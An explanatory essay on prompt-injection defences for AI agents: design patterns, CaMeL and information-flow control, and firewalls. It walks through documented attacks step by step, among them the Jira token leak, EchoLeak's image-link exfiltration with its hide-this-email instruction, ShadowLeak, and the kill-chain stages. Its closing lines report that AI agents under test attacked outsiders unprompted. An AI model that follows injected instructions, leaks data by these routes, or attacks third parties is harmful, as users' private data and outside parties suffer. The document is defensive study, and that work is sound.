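Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, is a quick way to tell which agents need such limits most. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software developers, explains that the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The office assistant has all three. Without strangers' mail it would never read the white type, without the file search it couldn't find the salaries, and without outgoing mail it couldn't send them to anyone.

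The guide describes an attack on Jira, a program for tracking work, at a company whose customers' support tickets went into Jira automatically. The attacker's ticket asked the AI assistant to find long strings beginning with "eyj", as a common kind of login token does, and list them in a comment on the ticket. The public could read the comment, so the assistant could leak the tokens without an email account. An agent that can load an image from the web can also leak data, because the address it requests may contain the data.

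The guide recommends splitting up tasks that seem to need all three ingredients. For example, a programmer with a fault in her company's system might have an agent read the code and list questions in one session. A second session, with access to the web but not the code, searches public forums for answers, and a third uses them to repair the code. The programmer reads the notes passed between sessions because they could carry an injection from a forum.

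The trifecta only covers theft, and a stranger who wants the assistant to delete a message doesn't need an outgoing channel. David C recommends a broader rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. A stranger has no right to search the company's files or send mail in the user's name, so the assistant loses both rights when it opens the stranger's email. The rule is easy to enforce in code, but an assistant that follows it can't forward the maintenance mail after reading the stranger's message unless the software starts afresh for each message or decides the actions before the assistant reads the message.

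### Deciding before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to contain a model that may be deceived. All six follow from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
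| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Little, since outside text never reaches the model |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
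| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools. Another, without tools, reads outside text and stores its answers where the first can pass them on but not read them | Falsify the stored answers |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program, which calls tools and models without tools | Falsify data inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the earlier step, for example a database search |

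The last pattern is for users who attack the system themselves, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount.

In one of the group's ten case studies, an assistant ranks job applicants. If a single model reads all the CVs, an applicant can hide an instruction in his CV to reject everyone who worked for a certain company. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each CV and fills in a form with entries such as years of experience. An applicant can still make that model overstate his own experience, but this has the same effect as lying in the CV, which employers already know how to check for.

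In other cases, the restrictions still leave room for harm or make the agent less useful. A file assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files can still find confidential files and move them to a public drive. For a programming agent, the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider lets the agent see other people's code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most. The agent then gets none of the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

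Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more optimistic about email. They think it very unlikely that the choice and order of an email assistant's actions should depend on untrusted text, so a fixed plan would barely limit the assistant. This is hard to reconcile with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's view that agents encounter legitimate instructions everywhere. One of the group's examples is "Reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting". The order of steps is fixed (read, search, reply), but the sender decides what the assistant searches for. The group acknowledges that a hidden injection could make the assistant also search for something confidential and encode it in the reply in invisible characters.

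### CaMeL and the stranger's email

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in April 2023. Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed it into CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with short examples. With CaMeL, the office assistant would handle the user's request as follows.

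1. A privileged model receives the request and nothing else. It writes a program in a restricted version of the language Python, which might look like this:

```
for message in get_new_mail():
    relevant = ask_reader("Is this about building maintenance?", message, yes_or_no)
    if relevant:
        send_email(to=tom, body=message)
    summary = ask_reader("Summarise this message", message, text)
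    show_user(summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the mail and labels each message with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. Wherever the program says "ask_reader", the interpreter hands the message to a second model that has no tools. The white type may well deceive this model, but the model can only answer in the form the program specifies.
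4. The interpreter labels every answer with the sources of whatever went into it, so a summary of the stranger's email counts as the stranger's text.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. The policy might allow an email only if the recipient is trusted. Tom is, because his name came from the user.

The white text is an instruction to search the salary files, but the program has no code for searching files. At worst, the stranger can spoil the summary or get the reader to answer yes, which sends Tom an odd email.

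The labels matter more when an argument comes from untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that in the original dual LLM pattern, whoever wrote that email could make the model reading it return another address, and the privileged model would send the reminder there without seeing the address. In CaMeL, the address has the label of the email it came from, so the interpreter sends the reminder only if the address is known or the user approves.

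Neither model had to recognise the attack. Like a parameterised query, CaMeL completes the instructions before the data arrives. A language model has no such stage, so CaMeL adds it outside the model. An ordinary tool call doesn't show whose words caused it, but the interpreter records where each argument came from. CaMeL's capabilities are tags on data, whereas Hardy's were unforgeable references to files, but both make permission depend on more than the privileges of the program that acts.

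The labels come from information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s. If a result *z* is made from *x* and *y*, its label is

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

where ⊔ stands for the least strict label that covers both. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and anything made partly from secrets is secret. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, think two policies are enough for most practical purposes. One allows an action with consequences only if trusted text led to the decision to take it. The other allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. Kolluri and most of the group work for Microsoft, which has a system of this kind called FIDES.

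Willison called CaMeL the first defence against prompt injection he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and liked that it didn't add more AI. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) also described it as apparently an important advance. But *Agentic AI and Security* quotes Schneier as saying that none of the agents people actually use is secure against these attacks.

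### The cost in completed tasks

Most groups use AgentDojo to measure how much these defences reduce task completion. Its 97 ordinary tasks cover banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" this test, but others have since found that it completes far fewer tasks than looser designs. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) each present a rival system and report results for CaMeL and for Progent, which checks tool calls against a list of permitted ones. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) tested their own design, which also fixes its plan first, with and without information-flow control. The table shows these results, including *Kairos* rows for two different models.

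| Source | System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| *Kairos* | CaMeL | 0.2% and 0.4% | 38.0% and 40.4% |
| *Kairos* | Progent | 11.5% and 5.4% | 78.2% and 82.1% |
| Girrens and Wang | SPA with flow control | 0% | 29.0% |
| Girrens and Wang | SPA without flow control | not compared here | 53.0% |

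The first and third rows may overstate the loss from using CaMeL, because they come from people who built rival systems and had little reason to get the best out of it. The SPA comparison is better controlled because only the flow control changed. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for such defences at up to 30%. CaMeL also uses more computing, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

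Fixed attacks like these were weak evidence for filters and trained models, but they are somewhat better evidence here because new wording can't add a line to a program that already exists. An attacker has to look for a gap in the policy or a bug in the interpreter instead.

Girrens and Wang explain most of their loss with a payment example. A user asks her agent to fetch an invoice and remember the details, and the next day she tells it to pay. If an attacker has changed the account number on the invoice, the agent can follow the right steps and still pay the wrong person. A strict integrity rule blocks this payment because the account number came from outside, but it blocks payment of a genuine invoice for the same reason. Employers solve this problem for human accountants with a checked list of suppliers' accounts, which an agent could also use if somebody maintained it.

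The choice of policy can matter as much as the system that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on the same enforcement system. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under a policy that tracked where each piece of data came from. The two policies may not stop the same attacks, so the higher completion rate may come with weaker security.

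Labels also tend to spread. An agent that reads one confidential document marks everything it does afterwards as confidential, and so does the next agent that receives its notes. This "label creep" was a problem in ordinary software long before agents existed. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated it in groups of agents, without running any language model. Labels spread less when agents communicated directly and when only a few of them had the sensitive tools. Adding agents also helped, but the number of connections to watch could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, so someone eventually has to decide that a piece of data no longer needs its label.

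Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison is unfair to containment because it sets a contained agent that gets no human help against an undefended agent that may take any action. Real products often make the user approve every consequential action, so the researchers counted how many approvals an agent needs. Even simple flow control cut that number by up to a factor of 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks, because the software could identify some actions as safe. A version in which the model was given the policies and planned its actions to fit them needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. Counting approvals seems the right comparison for a company that would otherwise supervise its agent, but not for one that would let it run unattended.

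### Several agents, or a whole screen

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent whose tools have clear meanings. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the guarantee can fail when agents call each other, even if each one runs CaMeL. They asked a system of three agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The attacker had put an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the data and the second had it summarised, and neither agent's planner saw it. The second agent put the summary into its request to the third, which sends messages. The third agent treated that request as its user's own words, so its planner read the injection and added a line that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

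The repair sends instructions and data to the next agent separately and keeps the labels attached. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the repair. The flaw was therefore rare in practice, but one working example refutes a guarantee. Ordinary software has also long had the problem of secure parts combining into an insecure whole.

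An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to contain. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write the whole plan without seeing the screen, with branches for what might appear on it. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of the best unprotected models.

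The plan kept injections from adding new actions, but attackers could still choose among its branches. For example, most plans include a step that finds and closes a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. A policy helps little, because an instruction to click a point on the screen doesn't specify what the click will do. They tried two checks, comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model, and found ways to deceive both.

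### Firewalls for language

Companies can also buy a product that sits in front of the model and looks for attacks. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this a standard part of AI systems. All seven authors work for NeuralTrust, a security vendor. The GAF is based on the web application firewall, which inspects requests to a website for signs of attacks such as SQL injection. The GAF would inspect what users type, what the model answers and what its tools return, and could block a message, remove part of it or cut off an answer halfway.

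One proposal takes the word "layer" literally. It adds an eighth layer, for meaning, to the standard seven-layer model of network communication, which runs from electrical signals up to applications. The lower layers work because a protocol defines exactly which messages are valid. The proposal itself describes interpretation at the eighth layer as probabilistic and dependent on context, so that layer lacks the defined interface that makes the others useful to engineers.

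Their firewall combines two kinds of control. The deterministic controls can limit how many requests a user makes, check her identity and restrict which tools an agent may call. The tool restrictions can serve as a reference monitor. The other controls look for malicious meaning using patterns, classifiers and often another language model, much like the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated. A buyer would do well to ask which kind stops the attack in a vendor's demonstration.

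Filters also make agents less useful. *CT0* (2026) describes a small test on AgentDojo, in which an unguarded agent completed 23 of 32 tasks and fell for 16 of 64 attacks. With one guard model, the agent fell for only four attacks but completed only 13 tasks, while with another it fell for two and completed 22. A guard that used fixed text patterns stopped every attack, but under attack the agent completed only 18 of 64 tasks, compared with 42 when unguarded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a simple firewall between the agent and its tools matched or exceeded the security of other defences and used far fewer input tokens than CaMeL. However, the paper's full title raises the possibility that this result reflects weak benchmarks more than strong firewalls.

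Vendrell Farreny and colleagues concede that nobody would need their product if every AI application were perfectly secure. They argue that developers rush, make mistakes and often lack expertise, and that a company with dozens of AI products needs one place to set rules for all of them. That is a fair case for buying a filter as an extra. Similarly, web application firewalls block many attacks on badly written websites, but the lasting fix for SQL injection was the parameterised query. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who understand how their product reduces it.

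### A lie that breaks no rule

A reference monitor checks actions, so it won't block a false sentence that the user is allowed to read. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to book a certain hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the planted recommendation along with the other reviews. The test counted this as a successful attack. The paper argues that its system had not failed, because the policy lets public reviews reach the user. Both views are defensible, but either way the fake review could lead the user to change her booking.

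In the email case, the stranger could write that the boiler inspection has moved to Friday, and the summary would repeat it. Ordinary mail programs also display lies, and the computers that spread the Emulex hoax worked as designed. But unlike a mail program, which shows the stranger's words under the stranger's name, the assistant restates them in its own words. If one model reads all the messages together, the white type in one can also make it omit or distort another. The program above avoids this by having the reader handle each message separately. The user still has to know that a summary is only as reliable as the message's sender.

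### Policies and approvals

CaMeL needs people to write its policies. Debenedetti and colleagues list this among its main limitations, and it makes Willison nervous, who after two decades in application security still hasn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. The limitation is familiar from ordinary security, where companies have always had to write rules for their firewalls and databases and have often got them wrong.

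*Bounded Agents* (2026) shows how such errors let attacks through. In 609 cases, the researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the attacker already fully controlled the model. This is a good test of containment because the model's resistance can't block the attack. Eighteen attacks got past the enforcement code, four of them because the policy omitted a dangerous combination of actions.

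A policy can also be so narrow that it blocks useful work. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that Progent preserved 93.7% of useful work in one set of tests and 69.2% in another, and attributes the difference to the limits of any list of permitted actions. Models can help write policies. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a model drafts two policies for each request and people check them. One such policy calls a language model to check that uploaded files contain no secret keys. That may be practical, but it makes part of the monitor depend on a model's judgement again.

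When a policy can't decide, the software usually asks the user, and a user who gets too many requests starts to approve them all. Phone users who grant every permission an app requests have the same habit. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability applies here, since a check that people routinely approve without scrutiny protects very little.

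Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of approval requests by letting the user endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, she approves the email once instead of approving each job. This should make her more attentive, but it makes a single mistake more serious, and she still can't see white type. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a careful user can miss data hidden in a reply. They also describe a hijacked programming agent that mentions a malicious package in the code, leaving the programmer to install it when the program fails to run.

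### Requests without a fixed plan

Least privilege requires someone to know what access a task needs before it starts. That is easy for "summarise my new mail and forward anything about maintenance to Tom", but the access needed for "deal with my mail" depends on what the mail contains. One message may require a refund, another a calendar change and a third a search of old contracts. Foerster and colleagues describe tasks whose steps are in the untrusted text as a fundamental limitation of designs like CaMeL and FIDES. FIDES lets the planner read such text if it has to, but then treats the planner as untrusted and restricts what it may do next, often just when the user wants it to act.

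Ordinary software has this problem to a much smaller degree. A payroll program has a known purpose, so an administrator can decide its permissions when she installs it. The closest older parallel is again an employee. An employer can limit the harm from an employee's bad decisions but can't rule them out.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to give reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for particular applications. A company that wants firm limits today would have to replace "deal with my mail" with several narrower requests, and the user would then make many of the decisions she wanted the assistant to make.

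## Where do attacks on deployed AI systems succeed?

Companies already sell assistants much like the one in the email case. One is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chat messages and adding them to a language model's prompt. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found that an attacker could steal confidential data through Copilot by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. The attack had to get past each safeguard Microsoft had placed around the model, so it is fairly easy to tell which failures were in the model and which were in ordinary software.

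### How EchoLeak worked

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot. An attacker with no account at the company needs only an employee's email address. The attacker sends the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, then waits until the employee asks Copilot a question that makes it retrieve that email.

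| Link in the chain | What failed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The email passes Microsoft's filter for prompt injections | The filter was a trained classifier, and the email read like a note to an employee and never mentioned AI | Model |
| Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files | The retrieval software mixed an outsider's text with company data | Ordinary software |
| Copilot puts the most sensitive item it has into a web address | The language model followed the email's instructions | Model |
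| The address stays in Copilot's answer | A filter removed external links in the usual format but missed a less common one | Ordinary software |
| The employee's browser requests the address without a click | The answer presented the address as an image, and browsers load images automatically | Ordinary software |
| The request reaches the attacker's server | The browser could load images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address on request | Ordinary software |
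| The answer doesn't mention the email | The language model followed an instruction to leave it out | Model |

Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. She does have to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many common office topics.

Four of the seven failures were in ordinary software. The Teams failure was a server-side request forgery, a long-known type of attack in which the attacker gets a server to make a request for him. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, divide the chain slightly differently and look up each step in two OWASP lists, one for language models and one for web applications. They find a category for every step in both, though they have doubts about one web category, so we can't tell from the categories alone whether EchoLeak was an AI attack.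 The public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) lists the flaw under the general class for injection, which covers software that fails to neutralise "special elements" in its input, although an email in plain English has no such elements.

Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and installed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to do. Reddy and Gujral, who worked only from public material, report two changes. Copilot now strips the less common kind of link and embedded images from external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from Copilot's sources in some situations. Both are changes to ordinary software. The second makes Copilot less useful because it may miss relevant information in a customer's email.

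This is good evidence for the layer view. If Copilot's output filter had recognised every kind of link, the theft would have failed even though the model had followed the email's instructions. Blocking the image request would have helped less, because the user might still have clicked the link. But only Microsoft could have made either change. Ravia writes that, as far as his group knows, no customer setting would have prevented the attack.

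Ravia describes the chain as a mixture of traditional vulnerabilities with an AI vulnerability "at its core". He compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it, which makes it another confused deputy. He proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where an outsider's text leads a model to use data from beyond that text. He argues that the term "stack overflow" helped engineers develop stack canaries, which are known values placed near the return address that a program checks for signs of an overflow before it returns. A precise name may also help here, though Ravia's employer sells a product for the problem he named. But the rule that an outsider's email should not lead a model to use internal data is close to the information-flow policies that CaMeL and FIDES already enforce.

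### Closing one exit at a time

Microsoft had dealt with a similar theft from Copilot the year before. *Trust No AI* (2024), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an attack chain reported in February 2024. A phishing email got Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, in invisible characters. The theft worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, and six months later Aim Security had a chain that didn't need a click.

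Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In each, the attacker gets instructions into the prompt, then finds a way to send data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a later one, ShadowLeak, against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. When a user connected the agent to her Gmail account, a stranger's email could make it look up sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the approved list in her browser would not have blocked it, and her employer's monitoring might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

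Vendors have mostly responded by blocking whichever channel the latest attack used to send data out. Amazon went further with its assistant Q for Business and stopped displaying links at all, according to *Trust No AI*. Like the defaults that reduced cross-site scripting, this doesn't require anyone to anticipate every unusual way to write a link. It works for a chatbot that only answers questions, but an agent with permission to send email can also leak data by email, and its owner wants to keep that channel open.

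### The promptware kill chain

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, bring 36 such attacks together, from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that prompt injection has become the first step of longer operations that resemble malware, and they call the text that drives these operations "promptware". A kill chain is a list of the stages an attacker goes through, and Lockheed Martin published the best-known version for computer attacks in 2011. Theirs has seven stages:

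1. Initial access: the attacker's text gets into the model's prompt.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do what its training or its developer's instructions forbid.
3. Reconnaissance: the text has the model find out which files and tools it can use.
4. Persistence: the text stays somewhere the model will read it again, such as a mailbox or the assistant's long-term memory.
5. Command and control: the model regularly fetches new instructions from the attacker.
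6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other programs, agents or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, takes money or runs code.

In one example, the title of a Google Calendar invitation contained an instruction for Google's assistant to wait until the victim typed a word such as "thanks" and then open a Zoom call. The assistant read the title when she asked about her calendar, and the call it later opened streamed video of her. The delay defeats a defence that fixes the agent's plan before it reads outside text, because the invitation leaves the current plan unchanged but stays in the conversation, where it can influence the next plan.

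The table shows how many stages the attacks covered.

| Period | Attacks | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Six or seven stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

By these figures, 22 attacks reached four or more stages, while the paper's abstract gives at least 21 and its introduction at least 15. About half of the 36 attacks involved persistence and 11 involved lateral movement. Only one involved reconnaissance, and two involved command and control through prompts. Several others used prompt injection only to install conventional malware, which then handled remote control.

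Brodt and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that attacks have grown steadily more complex. Their early period has just three attacks, and they count any instruction in a stored email or document as the persistence stage. EchoLeak therefore reaches four stages largely because its email was stored in a mailbox.

They also don't explain how they chose the 36, which they call "prominent" in one place and "popular" in another. Going by their reference list, Rehberger found 12 of the 36, and Ben Nassi, one of the paper's authors, worked on three more. The list is a good guide to what skilled researchers can do, but not to how often criminals do it.

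### Why borrow from malware, and does it fit?

Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) explain the choice in a summary for Lawfare. They think prompt injection can't be fixed in current language models, so defenders should assume attackers will get in and try to stop them at a later stage. A kill chain gives security teams a familiar list of these stages. The paper's review of defences found many against the first two stages, only a few against command and control or lateral movement, and none against reconnaissance.

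Brodt and colleagues also want to replace the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection, because they think it understates the damage prompt injection can do. They write that SQL injection usually affects only a database, whereas prompt injection can reach whatever the application can. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because the MOVEit attackers used SQL injection to install a remote-control program on the server.

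Kodem Security's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026) reviews an earlier version of the paper, which had five stages. Kodem, which sells application security, likes the emphasis on what happens after the injection but thinks the malware model fits poorly. Promptware is text that a model may or may not follow, rather than a program that a computer executes. It often persists only if the right question brings it up again, and it spreads only where people have connected their systems in a way that allows it.

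Kodem's best argument is about the second stage, where the paper treats the model's trained refusals as the barrier that a jailbreak removes. Kodem argues that the real barrier is what the tools permit, and that many serious failures need no jailbreak. EchoLeak supports this argument, because Copilot is meant to summarise company documents and the attack didn't require any output that its training forbade. Kodem also doubts that two analysts would assign the same attack to the same stages, which is reasonable given that the paper's own totals vary.

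Some cases do fit the malware model well. In a 2024 demonstration, a malicious email spread like a worm by getting an AI email assistant to copy the attacker's text into the messages it drafted, which then infected the recipients' assistants. Brodt and colleagues also say that they intend the stages as an aid to thinking and that real attackers may skip or merge them. Both sides recommend much the same defence, which is to assume the model will be deceived and restrict what it can do, so a security team could follow that advice without deciding whether the text was malware.

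### Ordinary flaws in AI software

A company that runs its own models also depends on a lot of conventional software, which attackers can target without tricking the model. In *SoK*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) survey attacks on compound AI systems, which combine several models with databases, tools and other programs. They searched the CVE catalogue and found familiar flaws throughout the software these systems use, including SQL injection in LangChain, a framework for building AI applications, and memory errors in PyTorch and TensorFlow, which developers use to build and run models.

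One common flaw is unsafe loading of model files. A model file should contain only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but many developers have saved models in Python's pickle format, which can also contain code that runs when someone opens the file. An attacker can publish a useful-looking model, and anyone who loads it runs the attacker's code. Banerjee and colleagues list a flaw in Hugging Face's software that let attackers run code this way.

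As with the username and the buffer overflow, the program treats data as instructions. This flaw can also be fixed properly. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the numbers and their description, so loading a file can't run code. The flaw is in AI software, but it doesn't depend on how a language model works.

Exposed servers are another ordinary problem. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines, doesn't require a password by default, so a company that makes it reachable from the Internet lets strangers use its models. Other exposed servers give strangers more access. Langflow, a tool for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen, had a function that checked whether Python code was valid. The function ran parts of the code during the check and didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could run code on it.

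CISA added this Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025. The next month, the security company Trend Micro reported that attackers were using it to install a botnet program called Flodrix. Banerjee and colleagues had already listed an earlier access-control flaw in Langflow. A missing login check is among the oldest mistakes in web development, and Langflow's developers fixed it in the usual way, by releasing a version that requires a login for the function.

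### Attacks that combine hardware, software and models

Banerjee and colleagues think researchers too often study each level of an AI system separately. They illustrate how an attack could cross all of them:

1. A prompt injection gets an AI application to send a crafted input to a software library.
2. The input triggers a bug in the library, which makes it read the same rows of memory over and over.
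3. The repeated reading causes Rowhammer, which flips bits in neighbouring rows where the model's weights are stored.
4. The altered weights make the model misclassify what it is given.

This example is hypothetical, and its third step is the hardest because the weights have to be next to memory that the attacker can make the library read. Banerjee and colleagues also note that many large models tolerate a few flipped bits.

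They argue more generally that one attack can supply what another needs. Some attacks on models require knowledge of the model's internal design, which outsiders normally lack. But a customer renting space on the same cloud machine may be able to work out the design from small differences in timing, because the programs share a cache, and could then carry out the attack without an insider's help. A company whose threat model treats each level separately could dismiss both attacks as impractical.

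Such combinations support treating the model as part of the stack rather than as a separate concern. A specialist who studies only prompts would not look for Rowhammer, and a hardware specialist might not realise that a stranger's email could trigger the memory access.

### What Microsoft's red team found

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team up to October 2024. The team looked for both old and new flaws in the same products, and one lesson is that language models "amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones".

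Bullwinkel and colleagues' example of an old flaw is a video-processing AI application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, with a known request-forgery flaw. An attacker could upload a crafted video file to make the service send requests to internal Microsoft systems that the attacker couldn't reach directly. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. Neither the flaw nor the repair involved the model. The paper also cites an attack by other researchers on encrypted conversations with GPT-4 and Copilot. The encrypted traffic leaked the lengths of the tokens, which were enough to reconstruct answers. This flaw was also in how the product sent data, not in the model.

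The team describes a new flaw, prompt injection through documents, which it has used in several operations to extract private data. It recommends cleaning the input and training models to rank instructions by source, but warns that these measures only reduce the risk. A developer has to assume that a model which reads untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information in its prompt.

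To explain their method, they describe an assistant that summarises a user's email and a scammer who sends it a hidden instruction to output a malicious link. They published this in January 2025, the same month Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft. So Microsoft understood this kind of attack and had built filters against it, but the attack still worked. It is hard to blame that on the kind of ignorance that left web developers open to cross-site scripting in 2003.

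Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless expect today's prompt injections to become like the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, which engineers never eliminated but largely brought under control. They argue that defenders only need to make an attack cost more than it is worth. That goal is sensible, but the defences that made overflows expensive to exploit have no equivalent inside a language model. The comparison would be more accurate for defences around the model, such as the isolated environment Microsoft used for FFmpeg.

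### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The team also learned that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. This lesson draws on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), in which Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues criticised research on attacks against machine learning. Much of that research used gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect a model's output and so can be used to find the most damaging change. Computing them usually requires full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Apruzzese's group examined 100 phishing pages that had apparently evaded a machine-learning detector. The criminals had used techniques such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

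Language models have made the simple approach even easier, since an attacker can now write the attack in ordinary English. For EchoLeak, for example, Ravia's group considered adding random characters throughout the email so that Copilot's search system would match it to more questions, and tested the idea on a public OpenAI model. But they didn't know which search system Copilot used, so they wrote sections with everyday office headings instead.

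Research has also moved closer to practice. Most of the attacks that Brodt and colleagues collected targeted available products rather than laboratory models. Sophisticated attacks no longer have to use gradients, because a language model can search for attacks that work, as it did for Nasr and colleagues. But the best-documented attacks on language models still come from researchers, whose aims and patience differ from those of criminals.

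### What the record can support

None of these collections can show what share of attacks on AI systems exploit the model and what share exploit ordinary software. Brodt and colleagues exclude flaws such as buffer overflows by definition. Banerjee and colleagues took their software flaws from a catalogue of mostly ordinary ones. Microsoft's team looked for both kinds but doesn't report how many of each it found.

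Published cases aren't a random sample of attacks. Researchers prefer new kinds of flaw, and security companies have reason to publicise the kinds their products address. Thieves don't publish their attacks, and a company that lost data through an exposed model server might well report it as an ordinary breach.

Even the cause of a known theft can be unclear. In March 2025, aixbt, an AI agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, lost about $100,000. Brodt and colleagues present this as a case of promptware and cite two news reports. According to one headline, the agent was "scammed" into sending the money; according to the other, a hacker gained access to its control panel. If the second is right, the thief simply broke into an account. In another of their cases, an agent called Freysa did pay out $47,000, but Freysa was a public game that invited people to try to get the money.

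Within these limits, the evidence supports the layer view on where a company should start. The Langflow attackers needed no new techniques, and EchoLeak depended on ordinary weaknesses that Microsoft could fix. The evidence also supports the separate-domain view on why such thefts keep recurring. Microsoft closed one way of getting data out of Copilot in 2024, but researchers soon found another, because the model would still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

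Attacks may have gone unnoticed even though there are no known victims. Microsoft reported that nobody had used EchoLeak against its customers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats ShadowLeak as a researchers' finding, not as evidence of a campaign. But the EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and ShadowLeak could have left no trace on the victim's network. A company that lost a file in either way might have had no reason to investigate.

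## What changes when the AI component itself attacks?

EchoLeak and similar attacks began when someone outside the company wrote a malicious text. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents they were testing had attacked outsiders with no such person involved. Schneier calls protection against this "security from AI."

Generative AI is harder to treat as a layer in these cases, because the owner of a layer normally considers only who might attack it and from where. If the AI component itself looks for flaws in its surroundings, the owner also has to consider what it will try next.

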